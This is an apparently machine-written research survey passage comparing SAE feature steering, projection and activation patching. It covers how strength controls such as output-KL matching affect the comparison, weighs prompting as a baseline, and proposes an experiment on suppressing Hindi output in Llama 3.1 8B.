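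Matching the total size of the edits preserves each method's pattern across tokens, but it counts a change at an unimportant token as much as one at the token where the model selects its answer. Output KL measures how much the edit changes the output, but two edits with the same KL can make different words more likely.

The choice of text for measuring KL matters too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matches edits by their average KL on neutral sentences rather than on the outputs under test, and warns that equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of the task. This matching fails for soft scaling, because a good Hindi feature is inactive on neutral English sentences. The KL there is zero whatever the scaling factor, so no factor can match projection's KL. The change in English is also one of the side effects you want to compare, so equalising it would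 hide the difference.

### How the control changes the result

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, not the Zhang group that wrote the survey) tried all three controls on the same patches. Llama 3.1 8B read the beginning of a recipient sentence and had to continue it with "is" or "are". The donor sentence differed only in whether its subject was singular or plural. The researchers copied the activations of 12 SAE features from the donor run to the recipient run at layer 15, and counted a transfer when the donor's verb became more likely than the other.

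They built each patch in two ways. For the reference patch, they took the feature activations from the SAE's encoder. For the alternative, they recalculated the activations of the same active features to reconstruct the vector as closely as possible, which can change the patch's direction as well as its size. They then equalised the two patches' strengths and measured the remaining gap between their effects on the verbs' raw scores.

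On 304 new inputs, matching total size left an average gap of 0.181. The alternative patch lost 11 of the reference patch's 175 transfers and gained one on another input. Matching output KL left a gap of 0.021 and preserved every transfer decision. Matching at each token gave results between these two. All these gaps are small compared with the reference patch's effect on an earlier set of Llama inputs, where it typically changed one verb's lead over the other by about 3.3, but a small gap can still reverse a close decision.

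The order was different on 24 inputs where Gemma 2 2B had to choose between "himself" and "herself". Matching size at each token left a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching output KL and 0.085 for matching total size. The two patches pointed in almost exactly the same direction and differed mainly in how their size was spread over the tokens, which is the difference this control corrects. The control succeeded on only these 24 of the 42 inputs, and Zhang and colleagues could not calculate a confidence interval for them.

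Output KL succeeds partly by construction, because Zhang and colleagues chose the multiplier by running the model on the same input they were about to score, and the KL they matched included the probabilities of "is" and "are". When they left those two words out, the Llama patch lost two transfers. On 40 of the gender inputs, leaving out the two answers produced a gap of 0.139, compared with 0.089 without any matching. They therefore treat the calibration as a diagnostic of how much two patches still differ once their KL is equal.

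Matching works less well when a method's strength has to be fixed beforehand, as it does in practical use. Zhang and colleagues also tested patches constructed to differ more from the reference, and used other sentences to choose a single multiplier for all of them. In Gemma 2 9B, the average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of the 346 inputs.

Some edits can't be matched to the target KL, even with a separate multiplier for each input. Of 504 constructed patches, 26 missed the target at every multiplier tried, up to 2. Before matching, the gaps for these 26 averaged 1.975, compared with 0.752 for the others, so reporting only the matched inputs would have left out the inputs with the larger average gap.

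Two interventions with equal KL can have different effects on the target. Zhang and colleagues weakened a patch of agreement features until its KL matched that of patching six randomly chosen features. On the 25 inputs where the KLs could be matched, patching the agreement features changed the verbs' relative scores by 0.730, while patching the random ones changed them by 0.098.

All of these experiments compare versions of one feature patch, and none includes soft scaling or projection, so they can't show which of the three methods is best. But they give good reason to expect that a close ranking would depend on the control.

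### Prompting as the baseline

The obvious alternative to an edit is to ask the model to write in English. An instruction has no factor or vector length to match, so it can be compared fairly with an edit only by results.

Zwirner and colleagues compared prompting, SAE steering and an older method that steers individual neurons. They had three models translate English into five languages. SAE steering beat neuron steering in all 15 combinations of model and language, often by a wide margin. In Llama 3.1 8B, 74% of outputs were in Chinese with SAE steering and 1% with neuron steering. But prompting had the highest BLEU score in all 15 combinations, partly because stray text followed the steered translations.

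When Llama had to answer English questions in another language, steering did better. The German results appeared earlier, and these are the other two languages:

| Language | Method | Answers in that language (%) | Joint accuracy (%) | Correct among those answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Prompting | 29 | 18 | 62 |
| Spanish | Steering | 80 | 44 | 55 |
| Spanish | Both | 95 | 64 | 67 |
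| Chinese | Prompting | 20 | 13 | 65 |
| Chinese | Steering | 82 | 46 | 58 |
| Chinese | Both | 96 | 55 | 57 |

Steering produced far more answers in the right language than prompting did, but a smaller share of them were correct. The size of that drop is uncertain, and so is whether there was one, because the prompting figures are based on only 29 Spanish and 20 Chinese answers. Combining steering with prompting gave the best joint accuracy in every language.

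The comparison probably favors steering. Zwirner and colleagues tried three features per language and reported the best one. They also used base models, which are not specially trained to follow instructions, so a chat model might well have followed the prompt more often. In the translation task, halving the steering strength sharply reduced both BLEU and the share of outputs in the right language, so SAE steering would have looked much worse if the study had used half the strength.

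AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, is a harder test of steering because it uses chat models. The model has to follow an instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball, and a second model rates how fluent the response is and how well it follows the instruction and includes the concept. The original study concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor feature labels were partly to blame. They labelled features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B by finding those whose activity best predicted users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They then fixed each feature at an activation value chosen for that feature, whereas the original study had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, on several Stack Exchange sites.

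Steering still trailed prompting overall, though it nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the concepts were simpler, so some of steering's gain may have come from easier goals. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for production. AxBench tests only whether a model can introduce a concept, so its results may not predict how well an edit suppresses Hindi.

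### A proposed head-to-head

No one has yet run the experiment proposed below. It would use one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one Hindi feature from an SAE trained on plenty of Hindi text. The researchers would first check that turning the feature down reduces Hindi output and that the feature is inactive on Bengali, Marathi and Nepali.

The test would need about 600 questions with short factual answers, each in a Hindi and an English version. In every prompt, the researchers would tell the model that it may answer in Hindi or English, so that a model steered away from Hindi can still answer in English. They would set the steering strengths on 200 questions and test the methods on the other 400. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two methods would be at most about 7 percentage points.

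Each method needs an adjustable strength:

- Soft scaling multiplies the feature's activation by s at every token after the opening marker.
- Projection removes a share λ of the component along d at the same tokens.
- Patching moves the last prompt token's vector part of the way to the donor's, by h′ = h + β(h_donor − h).

A one-feature patch doesn't need its own test, because with an English donor it would normally be the same as scaling to zero.

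The researchers would choose the s, λ and β that halve the share of Hindi answers on the first 200 questions. This gives the methods the same target effect, so their side effects can be compared. Each method must use a single setting for all questions, because scaling and projection could become the same edit if the researchers edited only one token and tuned the strength separately for each question. The researchers should report the size and KL of every edit, as well as any method that can't halve the share of Hindi answers at any setting.

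Scaling and projection would edit many more tokens than patching. Rerunning both on the last prompt token alone would show how much of any difference comes from the number of tokens edited.

The main control is a random direction with the same KL on the Hindi prompts as the Hindi edit. Matching length isn't enough, as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether models can report edits to their own activations. A random edit usually disturbs the model less than a meaningful one of the same length, which makes the meaningful one look more special than it is. Matching KL is hard in practice, and Ferrara managed it in only one of eight models.

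Editing a French feature would show whether any language feature has the same effect. The French feature should be inactive on Hindi text, so multiplying it would do nothing. The researchers would instead take the values of c from the Hindi edit and apply them along the French direction. For patching, the equivalent controls are donor vectors from an unrelated English question and an unrelated Hindi one. Finally, the researchers would test an instruction to answer in English, both on the unedited model and combined with each edit.

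Four scores would stay separate:

| Score | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Hindi suppressed | Share of answers in Hindi, including Hindi in the Roman alphabet |
| Meaning kept | Share of answers that are correct in either language, with joint accuracy for English alongside |
| English unchanged | KL and change in accuracy on the English versions of the questions |
| Repetition | Share of four-word runs that already occurred in the same answer |

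Counting correct answers in both languages avoids mistaking a successful switch to English for damage, and measuring joint accuracy avoids mistaking it for better reasoning.

### What the mathematics predicts

Scaling and projection should score about the same on the Hindi questions, because the feature should account for most of the component that projection removes from strongly Hindi tokens. Their settings may differ, however. If the encoder underestimates how much Hindi a token contains, scaling might need a factor below zero to reach a target that projection reaches at less than full strength.

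Scaling and projection should differ more on the English questions. Scaling should have a KL at or near zero, while projection still removes the overlap with other features, which was about a sixth of the feature's activation under the earlier assumption of random directions. By the square law for KL, a full projection should cause about a thirty-sixth (3%) of the KL that removing an amount equal to the feature's full activation would cause on the same text.

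An effect that small would fit the experiments by Wong and colleagues, in which projecting out Portuguese, Polish or Chinese features raised the loss mainly on that language. The bias term and the SAE's error could make the effect larger. Related directions could too, so the researchers should also measure KL on Bengali text. Repetition is harder to predict, but any increase is more likely with projection, because it continues after the answer switches to English.

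For patching, the prediction depends on the donor. If the donor is the English version of the same question, two of the scores become too high. The donor's vector may already contain the answer, which would raise the score for meaning. On an English question, the patch would replace the vector with itself, so the score for leaving English unchanged would be trivially perfect.

An average over many English prompts is a fairer donor for patching. With that donor, patching should lose the most meaning of the three methods, because it overwrites part of the question's vector at the last token, leaving only 40% of it at β = 0.6. The loss should be small at layers where little information about the question has reached that token, and larger at later layers. English answers should lose meaning in the same way, since the average replaces part of their vectors too.

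The prediction most worth testing is that scaling and projection do about the same damage for Hindi at the same level of suppression. If projection did much more, the model would have to be using something else along the Hindi direction, such as an overlapping feature or information the SAE failed to capture.
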